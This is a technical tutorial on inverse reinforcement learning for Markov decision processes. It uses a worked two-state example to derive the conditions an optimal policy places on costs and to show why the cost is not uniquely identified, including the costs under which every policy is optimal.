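# Does an optimal policy determine the cost function? The inverse problem for Markov decision processes

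## The inverse problem and what a unique answer would require

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of choices. Each choice has an immediate cost and affects the situation in which the agent makes the next one. Usually, the costs are known and the task is to compute the best behaviour. The inverse problem is to recover the costs from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. This is usually called inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning and inverse optimal control in engineering. Economists have studied a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice.

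In general, even an observer who knows the optimal policy exactly cannot determine the cost function from it. Describing how much remains undetermined requires some formal setup.

### States, actions and costs

A standard example from economics is John Rust's study of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of the Madison Bus Company, who repeatedly had to decide whether a bus needed a new engine or just routine maintenance. *4.4 Rust 1987*, a course page, describes how Rust modelled these decisions as an MDP. The state is roughly the engine's mileage, and the two actions are to replace the engine or keep it. Keeping an old engine gets more expensive as it breaks down more often, while replacing it costs a lot at once but returns the bus to like-new condition.

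A finite MDP has finitely many states s and actions a. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. It doesn't depend on earlier states or actions, which is what "Markov" means. The agent incurs the cost c(s,a) when it takes action a in state s. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later costs, so a cost of 1 incurred t steps from now counts as γ^t. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an MDP without its cost function an environment. The environment is the part of the MDP that the observer knows.

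A policy π is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probabilities of the various actions. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted total cost of starting in s and following π forever:

V(s) = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ·c(s₁,a₁) + γ²·c(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

Everything after the first term is γ times another total of the same kind, starting from the next state. For a policy that takes the single action π(s) in each state, this gives an equation for V in terms of itself:

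V(s) = c(s,π(s)) + γ·Σ P(s'|s,π(s))·V(s'), summed over next states s'.

The action value Q(s,a) is the total cost of taking some action a once, whether or not the policy would, and following the policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s'|s,a)·V(s').

The forward problem is to find a policy with the lowest possible total cost from every state. Write V* for that lowest total and Q* for the action values that go with it. Then

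V*(s) = the minimum over actions a of Q*(s,a).

This is the Bellman equation, and exactly one function V* satisfies it. Substituting any guess for V* into the right-hand side gives a new guess. Each substitution multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by at most γ, so repeated substitution converges to the same function from any starting guess. In each state, an optimal policy uses only actions with the smallest Q*. At least one optimal policy picks a single action per state, and there are others when two actions tie for the smallest Q*.

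In most machine-learning papers, agents maximise rewards, while in control engineering they minimise costs. A reward r(s,a) is the cost c(s,a) = −r(s,a), so a maximum becomes a minimum, and if a condition requires some combination of rewards to be at least zero, the same combination of costs must be at most zero. All formulas here use costs, including those taken from papers that use rewards.

### Two states

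The smallest case worth studying is deterministic, with states 1 and 2, actions *stay* and *move*, and a discount factor of 0.5.

| State | Action | Next state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | w |
| 1 | move | 2 | x |
| 2 | stay | 2 | y |
| 2 | move | 1 | z |

Suppose w = 2, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, so that staying in state 1 costs 2, staying in state 2 costs nothing, and moving in either direction costs 1. From state 2, the agent's best choice is to stay, for a total of 0. From state 1, it can stay forever, for a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, or move at once, for a total of 1. The optimal policy is therefore to move from state 1 and stay in state 2. Finding this policy from the four costs is the forward problem.

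In the inverse problem, the observer knows the policy and every column of the table except the last, and wants to find the four costs w, x, y and z. The observed policy moves from state 1 and stays in state 2. In state 2 the agent incurs cost y and stays there, with future costs weighted by half, so the policy's value there satisfies V(2) = y + 0.5·V(2), which gives V(2) = 2y. In state 1 it incurs cost x and moves to state 2, so V(1) = x + 0.5·2y = x + y.

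Neither w nor z appears, because the agent never stays in 1 or moves from 2 and so never incurs those costs. Half of the unknowns are therefore costs of actions the agent does not take. The observer can learn only that w and z were not low enough to make the agent choose those actions.

### What the observer knows

Observers usually have trajectories, which are records of states visited and actions taken, rather than the full policy. Amin and Singh treat these two kinds of data separately. With enough data, an observer can estimate the policy from trajectories using ordinary statistics. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if every state keeps recurring, the share of visits to state s on which the agent takes action a converges to the policy's true probability. If every action keeps recurring too, the same kind of counting gives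 the transition probabilities. They therefore split the task into estimating the policy from data and inferring the cost from the policy, and study only the second part. The inverse problem in its pure form likewise assumes that the observer knows the entire policy and the entire environment, so any remaining ambiguity cannot come from limited data.

It is generous to assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. If the agent always moves from state 1, the observer never sees what staying there would lead to and must learn that from another source, perhaps the physics of the system or the behavior of other agents. The discount factor is even harder to learn, since it depends on the agent's preferences as much as on the world. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) lists it among the quantities that must be fixed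 before choices can determine utilities. But the assumption strengthens negative results, because costs that are ambiguous to an observer who knows all this are also ambiguous to anyone who knows less.

The remaining assumption is about how the agent's costs lead to its behaviour. The basic version assumes that the agent is exactly optimal. Other versions assume that it chooses at random, with lower-cost actions more likely. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines a separate feasible set for each such model of behaviour, containing all the cost functions that fit the policy. Until random choice is explicitly introduced, a cost function "fits" if the observed policy is exactly optimal for it.

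### Sixty years of the question

The question is older than the name "inverse reinforcement learning". Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, started from an optimal policy and the constraints of a control problem, looked for "the criterion function or functions" behind the policy, and solved some simple cases. Most histories start a year later, with Kalman (1964). *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* sought *all* the performance indices that make a given control law optimal, and fully solved the problem for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. Both papers allowed for more than one answer.

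Economists, by contrast, studied the inverse problem to infer people's utilities from their choices. Cao and colleagues trace this work through Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 treatment of a static problem, in which each action's reward is immediate, to Thomas Sargent's 1978 dynamic model of the demand for labour. Rust's study of bus engines followed. In 1994 Rust showed that dynamic models of this kind are generically not identified, meaning that different utilities can produce the same choices. Magnac and Thesmar then worked out exactly how much the choices leave undetermined.

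Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to Cao and colleagues, he had already recognised that the problem is ill-posed. The founding technical paper is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, identifies the size of that set ("degeneracy") as a key issue, and proposes rules for choosing one reward from it.

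The two literatures developed largely in parallel, and researchers are still connecting them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents them side by side. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states its basic non-identification lemma in the notation of reinforcement learning and attributes it to the economists Magnac and Thesmar.

### Why not settle for the policy?

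*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts two uses Ng and Russell had in mind for recovering the cost: modelling how humans and animals learn, and building an artificial agent that performs well in some domain. In the first use, the cost is itself the object of study, so having the whole policy is not enough. One could build the agent by copying the policy, but Ng and Russell argued that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

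A cost function is not always a shorter description than a policy. In the two-state example, the policy is two choices and the cost is four numbers, and in any finite MDP a full table of costs has more entries than a list of one action per state. The cost is shorter only when it has a simple form, such as a few weights on a few features of the state, which is an extra assumption about the agent.

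Transferability is the better argument. Economists know it as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a model fitted to people's past decisions is a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy. People's decision rules change with their circumstances, but whatever they were optimising may stay the same. Cao and colleagues conclude from this that an observer who wants to predict behaviour in a changed environment needs the agent's actual rewards, and that rewards that merely match the old behaviour are not enough.

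The two-state example is already rich enough to show why. Compare the agent from before, with w = 2, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, to a second agent with the same costs except that x = 3. The second agent also moves from 1, since a total of 3 still beats the 4 of staying forever, and it also stays in 2. Their policies are identical. Now suppose that the passage from 1 to 2 deteriorates, so that an attempt to move succeeds only one time in four and otherwise leaves the agent in state 1, having paid x anyway. Trying until it works has a total cost V with

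V = x + 0.5·(0.75·V + 0.25·0), so V = 1.6·x.

Trying costs the first agent 1.6 and staying costs it 4, so it keeps trying. For the second agent, trying costs 4.8 and staying costs 4, so it stays in state 1. An observer who had copied the old policy would predict "move" for both agents and be wrong about the second. An observer who had inferred x = 1 when the truth was x = 3 would make the same mistake. So knowing a cost that fits the old policy does not guarantee any advantage over knowing the policy itself.

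While the environment stays as it was, none of this matters, and the old policy is all the prediction that anyone needs.

### Hadamard's three requirements

At the start of the twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a problem as well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. In the inverse problem, the data are the policy and the environment, and the solution is the cost function.

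Some cost function always makes the observed policy optimal, because every policy is optimal when the cost is zero everywhere. Existence is in question only when the observer requires costs of a particular form, as Kalman did with quadratic costs. The section on choosing one cost discusses this further.

When people in this field call the problem ill-posed, they usually mean that its solution is not unique, as the two agents above show. Economists call uniqueness "identification". Magnac and Thesmar define two sets of preferences as observationally equivalent if they lead to the same choice probabilities, and a model as identified if no two different sets of preferences are equivalent in this sense. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, since nobody expects behaviour to reveal whether an agent counts in dollars or cents. A weaker and more useful requirement is that all the costs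 that fit can be turned into one another by some known transformation, such as a change of units. The next three sections work out which costs fit and how far they fall short of even this weaker requirement. Later sections on random choice and on several environments examine possible remedies.

The third requirement, stability, is awkward here because of the forward problem. As Cao and colleagues note, an optimal agent typically uses one action per state, and its choice does not vary smoothly with its rewards. If w, y and z are fixed at 2, 0 and 1, the optimal policy is the observed one for every x between −2 and 4, but just past 4 the agent stops moving from state 1. A large change in the cost can therefore leave the observed policy unchanged, while a tiny one can change an action. The section on small errors and wrong assumptions covers how this affects an observer whose policy or transition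 probabilities are slightly off.

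## The conditions that an optimal policy imposes on costs

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a lower total cost from any starting state. An observer could find the costs that fit this definition by writing every policy's total cost as a formula in the unknown costs and requiring that the observed policy's total never exceed another's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, begins this way. In the two-state example, only four policies pick a single action per state, and at least one of them is optimal whatever the costs are, so a small table is enough for the whole comparison.

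| Policy | Total cost from 1 | Total cost from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| move from 1, stay in 2 (observed) | x + y | 2y |
| stay in both | 2w | 2y |
| move from both | (4x + 2z)/3 | (2x + 4z)/3 |
| stay in 1, move from 2 | 2w | w + z |

The observed policy is optimal if its entry is the smallest in each column, ties included. Comparing it with "stay in both" gives 2w ≥ x + y. Comparing it with "move from both" gives x + 2z ≥ 3y, and both columns lead to this same inequality. The last policy gives 2w ≥ x + y again, plus a new inequality, w + z ≥ 2y. But the new one is redundant, because it's just the average of the other two. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when

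w ≥ (x + y)/2 and z ≥ (3y − x)/2.

This method doesn't scale. Ten states and four actions give 4¹⁰ policies, more than a million, and the IISc slides list the exponential number of constraints as a drawback. Most of the inequalities are presumably redundant, as one was here, and the Bellman equation shows which ones to keep.

### One departure at a time

Suppose that the agent departs from its policy π only once, by taking some other action a in state s. Its total cost is then the action value Q(s,a) instead of V(s), where Q and V both belong to the observed policy. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the *margin* of action a in state s. In their Bellman form, the conditions are that no margin is negative:

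c(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s'|s,a)·V(s') ≥ V(s), for every state s and every action a.

An optimal policy clearly has to satisfy this. If some margin were negative, the agent could lower its total from s by departing once.

Conversely, if the inequalities hold, π is optimal. They directly rule out gains only from single departures, but they also imply that no combination of departures can lower the total cost. For the action that π takes, the inequality holds with equality, by the definition of V. So V(s) is the minimum of Q(s,a) over all actions, which means that V satisfies the Bellman equation. The only solution to that equation is V*, the lowest possible total cost from each state, so π achieves that minimum everywhere.

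In the example, V(1) = x + y and V(2) = 2y. Staying in state 1 once and then following the policy costs w + 0.5·(x + y), which is at least x + y exactly when w ≥ (x + y)/2. This is because staying for one step delays a cost of x + y, and the discount factor of 0.5 halves that cost. Staying is therefore worse than following the policy if w is greater than the (x + y)/2 saved, and equally good if they are equal. Moving from state 2 once and then following the policy costs z + 0.5·(x + y), which is at least 2y exactly when z ≥ (3y − x)/2. These are the two inequalities from the table, and this method doesn't produce the redundant one.

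With n states and k actions, the Bellman form has n(k − 1) inequalities that could fail, or 30 for ten states and four actions.

The inequalities are also linear in the costs, even though the Bellman equation contains a minimum. In the forward problem, V* depends on the costs through that minimum, and changing a cost may change which action attains it. An observer who knows the policy already knows which action attains the minimum. V is then a weighted sum of the costs the agent incurs, with weights that depend only on the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Each margin is therefore also a weighted sum of costs.

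If every unused action has a strictly positive margin, the observed policy is the only optimal one. If an unused action has a margin of zero, the agent could have taken it and still been optimal. When the policy mixes several actions in one state, all of them must have a margin of zero. For example, if an agent is exactly optimal and sometimes stays in state 1 and sometimes moves, then w = (x + y)/2. A mixed policy therefore gives an equation between costs, whereas a policy with one action per state gives only inequalities.

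### Ng and Russell's matrix form

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the best-known version of these conditions in machine learning, for rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. The formula is compact because the immediate reward cancels in every comparison between actions.

Let P_π be the matrix whose row s lists the next-state probabilities when the agent takes the observed action in state s. Let P_a be the corresponding matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state. Let R and V be the column vectors of rewards and values, with one entry per state. V is now the expected discounted total reward of the observed policy. The proof has four steps.

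1. The value satisfies V = R + γP_πV, or (I − γP_π)V = R, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of γP_π adds up to γ, which is below 1, so the series I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + … converges. Its sum is the inverse of I − γP_π, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.
2. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its own action has at least as high an action value as any other. In matrix notation, R + γP_πV ≥ R + γP_aV for every action a, where "≥" applies entry by entry.
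3. R appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by γ, assuming that it is above zero, leaves P_πV ≥ P_aV. In other words, the observed action leads on average to next states with at least as high a value as any other action does.
4. Substituting V from the first step gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a.

Every step is reversible, so the condition is necessary and sufficient. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh at Seoul National University, sets out the middle steps in the same order. Dividing by γ is a problem only when γ = 0. An agent with γ = 0 ignores the future, so under a state-only reward all of its actions are equally good and the policy imposes no condition.

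Ng and Russell stated the theorem for a policy that takes the same action, a₁, in every state. This loses no generality, because an observer can relabel the actions in each state so that the observed one is a₁. Slides from Brown University (2024) state it for a general policy and relabel the actions only later, when setting up an algorithm.

For costs, R = −c, and the sign reverses:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 becomes (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹c ≤ 0.

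The observed action must lead on average to next states with the lowest remaining cost.

If the cost in the two-state example depends only on the state, then w = x = c(1) and y = z = c(2). The observed policy leads to state 2 from either state, so both rows of P_π are (0, 1). The matrix I − 0.5·P_π has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), and its inverse has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). Multiplying the inverse by the costs gives V(1) = c(1) + c(2) and V(2) = 2c(2), which agrees with the earlier values. For the action *stay*, the matrix P_π − P_stay has rows (−1, 1) and (0, 0). The first row gives −V(1) + V(2) ≤ 0, or c(2) − c(1) ≤ 0. The second gives 0 ≤ 0, since the agent already stays in state 2. For *move*, the two rows are swapped, so the only condition is again c(2) − c(1) ≤ 0.

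So if costs depend only on the state, both inequalities reduce to c(1) ≥ c(2). An observer who sees the agent go to state 2 and stay there can conclude only that state 2 costs no more than state 1.

The same algebra works when costs depend on the action, though the result is less tidy because the immediate costs no longer cancel. Write c_a for the column of costs of action a and c_π for the column of costs that the policy incurs. The Bellman form is c_a + γP_aV ≥ V, and substituting V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹c_π gives

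c_a ≥ (I − γP_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹c_π, for every action a.

The left-hand side of the formula contains the costs of an action the agent may never take, and the right-hand side is a lower limit calculated from costs it does incur. In the example, the right-hand side for *stay* is half of V, so the first row is w ≥ (x + y)/2. The second row for *move* is the other inequality, z ≥ 2y − (x + y)/2.

### Counting visits

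The third derivation uses linear programming, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. It takes longer to set up, but it also covers agents that visit only some of the states, and it extends to infinitely many states and actions.

It begins by describing a policy through the visits that it makes. Let ν(s) be the probability that the agent starts in state s. The occupancy measure μ(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, so a visit at time t counts as γ^t. If the agent in the example starts in state 1, it moves once, at time 0, and then stays in state 2 at times 1, 2, 3 and so on. So μ(1,move) = 1 and μ(2,stay) = 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, while the other two entries are zero. The total cost of any policy is the sum of its visits multiplied by their costs,

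Σ μ(s,a)·c(s,a), summed over states and actions,

which here is x + y, as before.

Visits have to balance. The agent can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere, and an arrival comes one step after the visit that led to it, which brings in a factor γ:

Σ μ(s',a) over a = ν(s') + γ·Σ P(s'|s,a)·μ(s,a) over s and a, for every state s'.

Conversely, any non-negative numbers μ(s,a) that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. This policy takes action a in state s with probability μ(s,a) divided by the total for state s. If the total is zero, it can take any action. For this policy, the balance equations have only one solution, so its occupancy measure is μ.

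Finding an optimal policy is therefore the same as finding a non-negative μ that satisfies the balance equations and minimizes Σ μ·c. This is the primal linear program. Its objective and constraints are linear in μ, even though the total cost isn't linear in the policy.

Every linear program has a companion called its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the primal. Here that means one number u(s) for each state. The dual program is to make Σ ν(s)·u(s) as large as possible subject to

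u(s) ≤ c(s,a) + γ·E[u(s')], for every state s and action a,

where E[u(s')] is short for Σ P(s'|s,a)·u(s'). One can think of u(s) as a cautious estimate of the total cost from s. Since the inequality holds for every action, applying it again and again along the path of any policy shows that u(s) is at most the total cost of that policy. So no permitted u ever exceeds V*, and the dual is a search for the highest estimate that is still safe.

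### Duality and complementary slackness

The inequality in the dual leaves some slack for each state and action:

d(s,a) = c(s,a) − u(s) + γ·E[u(s')] ≥ 0.

The two programs fit together through one identity. Multiply the balance equation for each state by u for that state and add up the results. After rearrangement, this gives Σ ν(s)·u(s) = Σ μ(s,a)·(u(s) − γ·E[u(s')]). Subtracting both sides from the total cost Σ μ·c gives

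total cost of the policy − Σ ν(s)·u(s) = Σ μ(s,a)·d(s,a).

When u satisfies the dual's constraints, no term on the right is negative, so the cost of any policy is at least the value of any permitted u. This is called weak duality. Strong duality means that the lowest cost of any policy equals the highest value of any permitted u. For a finite MDP, taking u = V* proves this without a general theorem. The Bellman equation guarantees that V* satisfies the constraints, and its value, Σ ν(s)·V*(s), is by definition the cost of an optimal policy.

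When the gap is zero, the sum of μ(s,a)·d(s,a) is zero. No term is negative, so every term is zero. An optimal agent therefore takes an action in a state only if the slack d(s,a) is zero, meaning that the inequality is tight. This condition is called complementary slackness.

The inverse problem reads the same facts in the other direction. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, characterise in their Theorem 3.1 the costs for which a given policy is optimal from the start distribution ν. In a finite MDP, the theorem comes down to this: a policy with occupancy measure μ is optimal for the cost c exactly when some function u satisfies

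c(s,a) − u(s) + γ·E[u(s')] ≥ 0 for every state and action, and Σ μ(s,a)·(c(s,a) − u(s) + γ·E[u(s')]) = 0.

Suppose first that the policy is optimal for c, and let u = V*. The inequalities then follow from the Bellman equation. The policy's total cost equals Σ ν(s)·V*(s), so the left side of the identity is zero, and so is the right.

Suppose that some u satisfies both conditions. By the identity, the observed policy's total cost is Σ ν(s)·u(s). Any other policy also has a non-negative occupancy measure so, by the identity, its total cost is at least Σ ν(s)·u(s). No policy has a lower total cost than the observed one, which is therefore optimal.

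In this second half, u acts as a certificate that the policy is optimal. One can check the inequalities one at a time, without solving the MDP or looking at any other policy. In the example, setting u(1) = x + y and u(2) = 2y gives a certificate whenever the costs satisfy w ≥ (x + y)/2 and z ≥ (3y − x)/2.

Kamoutsi and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous states and actions, such as the positions and steering angles of a vehicle. Sums then become integrals, and strong duality is harder to prove. They assume that the states and actions form compact sets and that the costs and transition probabilities change at a bounded rate between nearby points. Their theorem adds an equivalent statement, in which the conditions hold to within every positive error. The section on small errors returns to such approximate versions. The observed policy may depend on the agent's whole history, because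 the conditions depend on the policy only through its discounted visits. In practice, an observer can estimate these visits from recorded trajectories.

### Why the three forms agree

Suppose that the agent visits every state, for instance because it has some chance of starting in each of them. Then μ(s,a) is positive exactly when the policy uses action a in state s, and the single equation of the theorem splits into many:

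- c(s,a) − u(s) + γ·E[u(s')] = 0 wherever the policy takes action a;
- c(s,a) − u(s) + γ·E[u(s')] ≥ 0 everywhere else.

The equalities amount to u(s) = c(s,π(s)) + γ·E[u(s')], the equation for the value of the observed policy. This equation has only one solution, so u = V. With V in place of u, the slack d(s,a) is Q(s,a) − V(s), the margin of action a, and the inequalities are the Bellman form. If the cost depends only on the state, it cancels when the observed action is compared with the others, leaving Ng and Russell's matrix condition with the inequality reversed because it is for costs instead of rewards. Kamoutsi and colleagues carry out this reduction in an appendix.

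For a policy with one action per state, the equations in the linear-programming form do not by themselves restrict the costs. There is one equation and one unknown u(s) per state, and the equations only determine these unknowns. In the example, moving from state 1 gives x − u(1) + 0.5·u(2) = 0 and staying in state 2 gives y − 0.5·u(2) = 0. For any x and y, the solution is u(2) = 2y and u(1) = x + y, which leaves only the inequalities for w and z as conditions on the costs.

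### An earlier use: the timing of a transplant

Operations researchers reached the same conditions by asking a more general question, how to find an objective that makes a given decision optimal. *Inverse Optimization*, a survey by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), describes how their methods changed. The earliest work compared the observed decision with every feasible alternative, as the table at the start of this section does, so it concentrated on problems with finitely many alternatives, such as shortest paths. In 2001 Ahuja and Orlin used complementary slackness instead and showed that the inverse of a linear program can also be a linear program. According to Chan and colleagues, inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning then developed in parallel with little contact.

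*Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences* (Erkin, Bailey and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to MDPs. It studies when a patient with liver disease should accept a transplant from a living donor. The state is the patient's health, measured by the MELD score of liver disease severity. The patient can accept the transplant or wait. The rewards are quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of poor health counts for less than a year of good health.

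The patient in their numerical example chose the transplant earlier than would have been optimal if every expected day of life counted equally, so at least one of the inequalities failed under those rewards. Raising the value of life after the transplant or lowering the value of the wait could repair it. Erkin and colleagues looked for constrained changes to the original rewards that would make the patient's choice optimal. Their solution lowered the value of life before the transplant and left the value of life after it unchanged. They suggest that the patient may have had a poor quality of life during the wait or may have wanted to get the decision over with. The observed choice fits both interpretations, and the second has little to do with health. The section on choosing one cost explains how such methods select one solution among many.

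### When the agent starts in one place

So far the observed policy has had to be optimal from every state. The theorem of Kamoutsi and colleagues requires only that it be optimal from the start distribution ν. If the agent never reaches a state, the action that the policy prescribes there has no effect on the total cost, so any action in that state is consistent with optimality from ν.

Whether this matters depends on where the agent starts. An agent that starts in state 1 moves to state 2 and stays, so it visits both states, and both inequalities apply as before. An agent that starts in state 2 never leaves it. Its only positive occupancy is μ(2,stay) = 2, so the theorem requires equality for staying in state 2 and nothing stronger than an inequality for the other three actions:

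- staying in state 2: y − 0.5·u(2) = 0, so u(2) = 2y;
- staying in state 1: w − 0.5·u(1) ≥ 0, so u(1) ≤ 2w;
- moving from state 1: x − u(1) + 0.5·u(2) ≥ 0, so u(1) ≤ x + y;
- moving from state 2: z − u(2) + 0.5·u(1) ≥ 0, so z ≥ 2y − 0.5·u(1).

Nothing fixes u(1) any more. The last inequality is easiest to satisfy when u(1) is as large as possible, and the largest value that the middle two allow is the smaller of 2w and x + y. The cost fits exactly when

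z ≥ 2y − min(w, (x + y)/2).

V*(1), the lowest total cost from state 1, is the smaller of 2w and x + y. The condition compares staying in state 2 with moving to state 1 and then doing whatever is best there, which may differ from what the observed policy prescribes.

Take w = 0, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1. Staying in state 1 has no cost, so moving from state 1 at a cost of 1 is suboptimal, and the inequality w ≥ (x + y)/2 fails. But an agent that starts in state 2 and stays there incurs no cost, which is optimal. An observer who required optimality in every state would rule out these costs, even though they are consistent with everything the agent actually does.

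The condition containing the minimum is equivalent to two linear inequalities, w + z ≥ 2y and x + 2z ≥ 3y, because requiring z plus the smaller of two numbers to be at least 2y is the same as requiring it for each number separately. These are the requirements in the right-hand column of the table. When the policy had to be optimal from both states, w + z ≥ 2y was redundant because 2w ≥ x + y was also required. Without 2w ≥ x + y, it is no longer redundant. In a larger MDP, eliminating u for all the unvisited states could produce a very long list of such inequalities, so it is usually better to keep u as an extra set of unknowns.

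In their finite case, Kamoutsi and colleagues derive separate conditions for each state from the single equation by treating an occupancy of zero as equivalent to the policy not using that action. This is correct if the agent has a positive chance of reaching every state. It fails in the example when the agent starts in state 2, because μ(1,move) = 0 even though the policy prescribes moving from state 1.

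The stronger notion of optimality is the natural one for the full inverse problem, in which the observer knows what the agent would do in every state and assumes that all of it is optimal. It applies from here on unless a start state is mentioned. An observer who has only trajectories from one starting point can conclude only that the costs satisfy the weaker conditions.

### Zero on one side

With all the costs collected on the left, the two inequalities of the example are

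2w − x − y ≥ 0 and x − 3y + 2z ≥ 0.

In the other forms, too, each inequality compares a quantity with zero. Each margin and each slack in the linear program is at least zero, and each entry of the matrix expression for costs is at most zero. None of the inequalities has a constant term, because the comparison between actions uses only costs and V, which is a weighted sum of costs. Geometrically, each inequality restricts the four costs to one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

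So an observer can learn from a policy how costs compare with one another, but not that some cost is at least 1, or even positive. Any number on the right-hand side of an inequality has to come from other information. If the observer also knows that x = 1 and y = 0, perhaps from a receipt, the inequalities become w ≥ 0.5 and z ≥ −0.5, which are bounds on actual amounts.

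## The zero cost and the other costs that make every policy optimal

Since none of the inequalities has a constant term, setting all the costs to zero satisfies them all. If c(s,a) = 0 everywhere, each term in the sum that defines V is zero, so every policy has a total cost of zero from every state. Every policy is therefore optimal, including the one the observer saw.

Zero cost satisfies all three forms of the conditions for every policy, because every margin is zero, the matrix expression is a column of zeros, and u = 0 is a certificate. The proof does not depend on the transition probabilities, the discount factor or the observed behaviour.

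A constant cost k also makes every policy optimal. The agent incurs k at every step whatever it does, so its total is k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ). In the two-state example, a cost of 1 for all four actions gives a total of 2 from either state under any policy.

### All the trivial costs

A cost is trivial if it makes every policy optimal. Constants are only a small part of the trivial costs, and there is an exact description of the rest. Every policy is optimal from every state if and only if some function u of the state satisfies

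c(s,a) = u(s) − γ·E[u(s')], for every state s and action a.

Suppose first that the cost has this form. The expected total over the first T steps is then the expectation of

[u(s₀) − γ·u(s₁)] + [γ·u(s₁) − γ²·u(s₂)] + … = u(s₀) − γ^T·u(s_T).

Everything between the first and last terms cancels. There are finitely many states, so u is bounded and the last term shrinks to zero as T grows. The total cost from s₀ is therefore u(s₀) under every policy.

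For the converse, suppose that every policy is optimal, and pick any state s and action a. Some policy takes a in s, and that policy is optimal. Optimal policies use only actions with the smallest Q*, so Q*(s,a) = V*(s), or c(s,a) + γ·E[V*(s')] = V*(s). Therefore c(s,a) = V*(s) − γ·E[V*(s')], which is the required form with u = V*.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves closely related results for rewards that may also depend on the next state. It calls a reward "conservative" if its discounted total depends only on where the agent starts, by analogy with force fields in physics where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the route. A constant cost k fits the formula with u(s) = k/(1 − γ) in every state. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives the same expression for rewards, with the sign reversed.

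The trivial costs form a space with one dimension per state, because two different functions u never produce the same cost. If they did, their difference h would satisfy h(s) = γ·E[h(s')] for every state and action. In the state where |h| is largest, the right-hand side has absolute value at most γ times that maximum, so h must be zero everywhere because γ < 1. With ten states and four actions, a cost function is a list of 40 numbers, and the trivial costs form a 10-dimensional space. The other 30 dimensions correspond to the 30 inequalities of the Bellman form, which all hold with equality exactly when the cost is trivial.

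### A trivial cost in disguise

In the two-state example, the formula gives

w = u(1)/2, x = u(1) − u(2)/2, y = u(2)/2, z = u(2) − u(1)/2.

With u(1) = 4 and u(2) = 0, the costs are w = 2, x = 4, y = 0 and z = −2. For each starting state, the total cost is the same under all four policies, even though an agent with these costs appears to dislike state 1, dislike leaving it even more, and enjoy returning to it.

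| Policy | Total cost from 1 | Total cost from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| move from 1, stay in 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2·0 = 0 |
| stay in both | 2·2 = 4 | 2·0 = 0 |
| move from both | (16 − 4)/3 = 4 | (8 − 8)/3 = 0 |
| stay in 1, move from 2 | 2·2 = 4 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

We can think of u(s) as a debt that the agent owes in state s. In state 1 it owes 4. It can pay all 4 and move to state 2, or pay 2 and stay, in which case the remaining 2 doubles to 4 by the next step. In state 2 it owes nothing, but it can borrow 2 by moving to state 1, where it will owe 4. The interest rate is 100 per cent per step, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between paying 2 now and 4 one step later, so no pattern of borrowing and repayment makes it better or worse off. Every trivial cost works like a loan whose interest rate matches the agent's discounting.

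Even an observer who knows every cost the agent incurs can't rule out that it's indifferent between all policies. In the previous section's receipt example, x = 1 and y = 0, which left w ≥ 0.5 and z ≥ −0.5. If both hold with equality, the cost is trivial. The same is possible for any x and y, since u(1) = x + y and u(2) = 2y always reproduce them. To rule out indifference, the observer would need information about the costs of the actions the agent doesn't take.

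Whether a cost is trivial can depend on the environment, because the formula contains an expectation over next states. In the deteriorated passage from the first section, an attempt to move from 1 succeeds one time in four. With x = 4, trying until it works now costs 1.6·4 = 6.4, while staying still costs 4, so the agent is no longer indifferent. For the cost to be trivial again, x would have to fall to 4 − 0.5·(0.75·4) = 2.5, which is the expected cost of an attempt that costs 4 when it succeeds and 2 when it fails. A cost attached to the actual transition in this way, as u(s) − γ·u(s'), stays trivial whatever the transition probabilities are.

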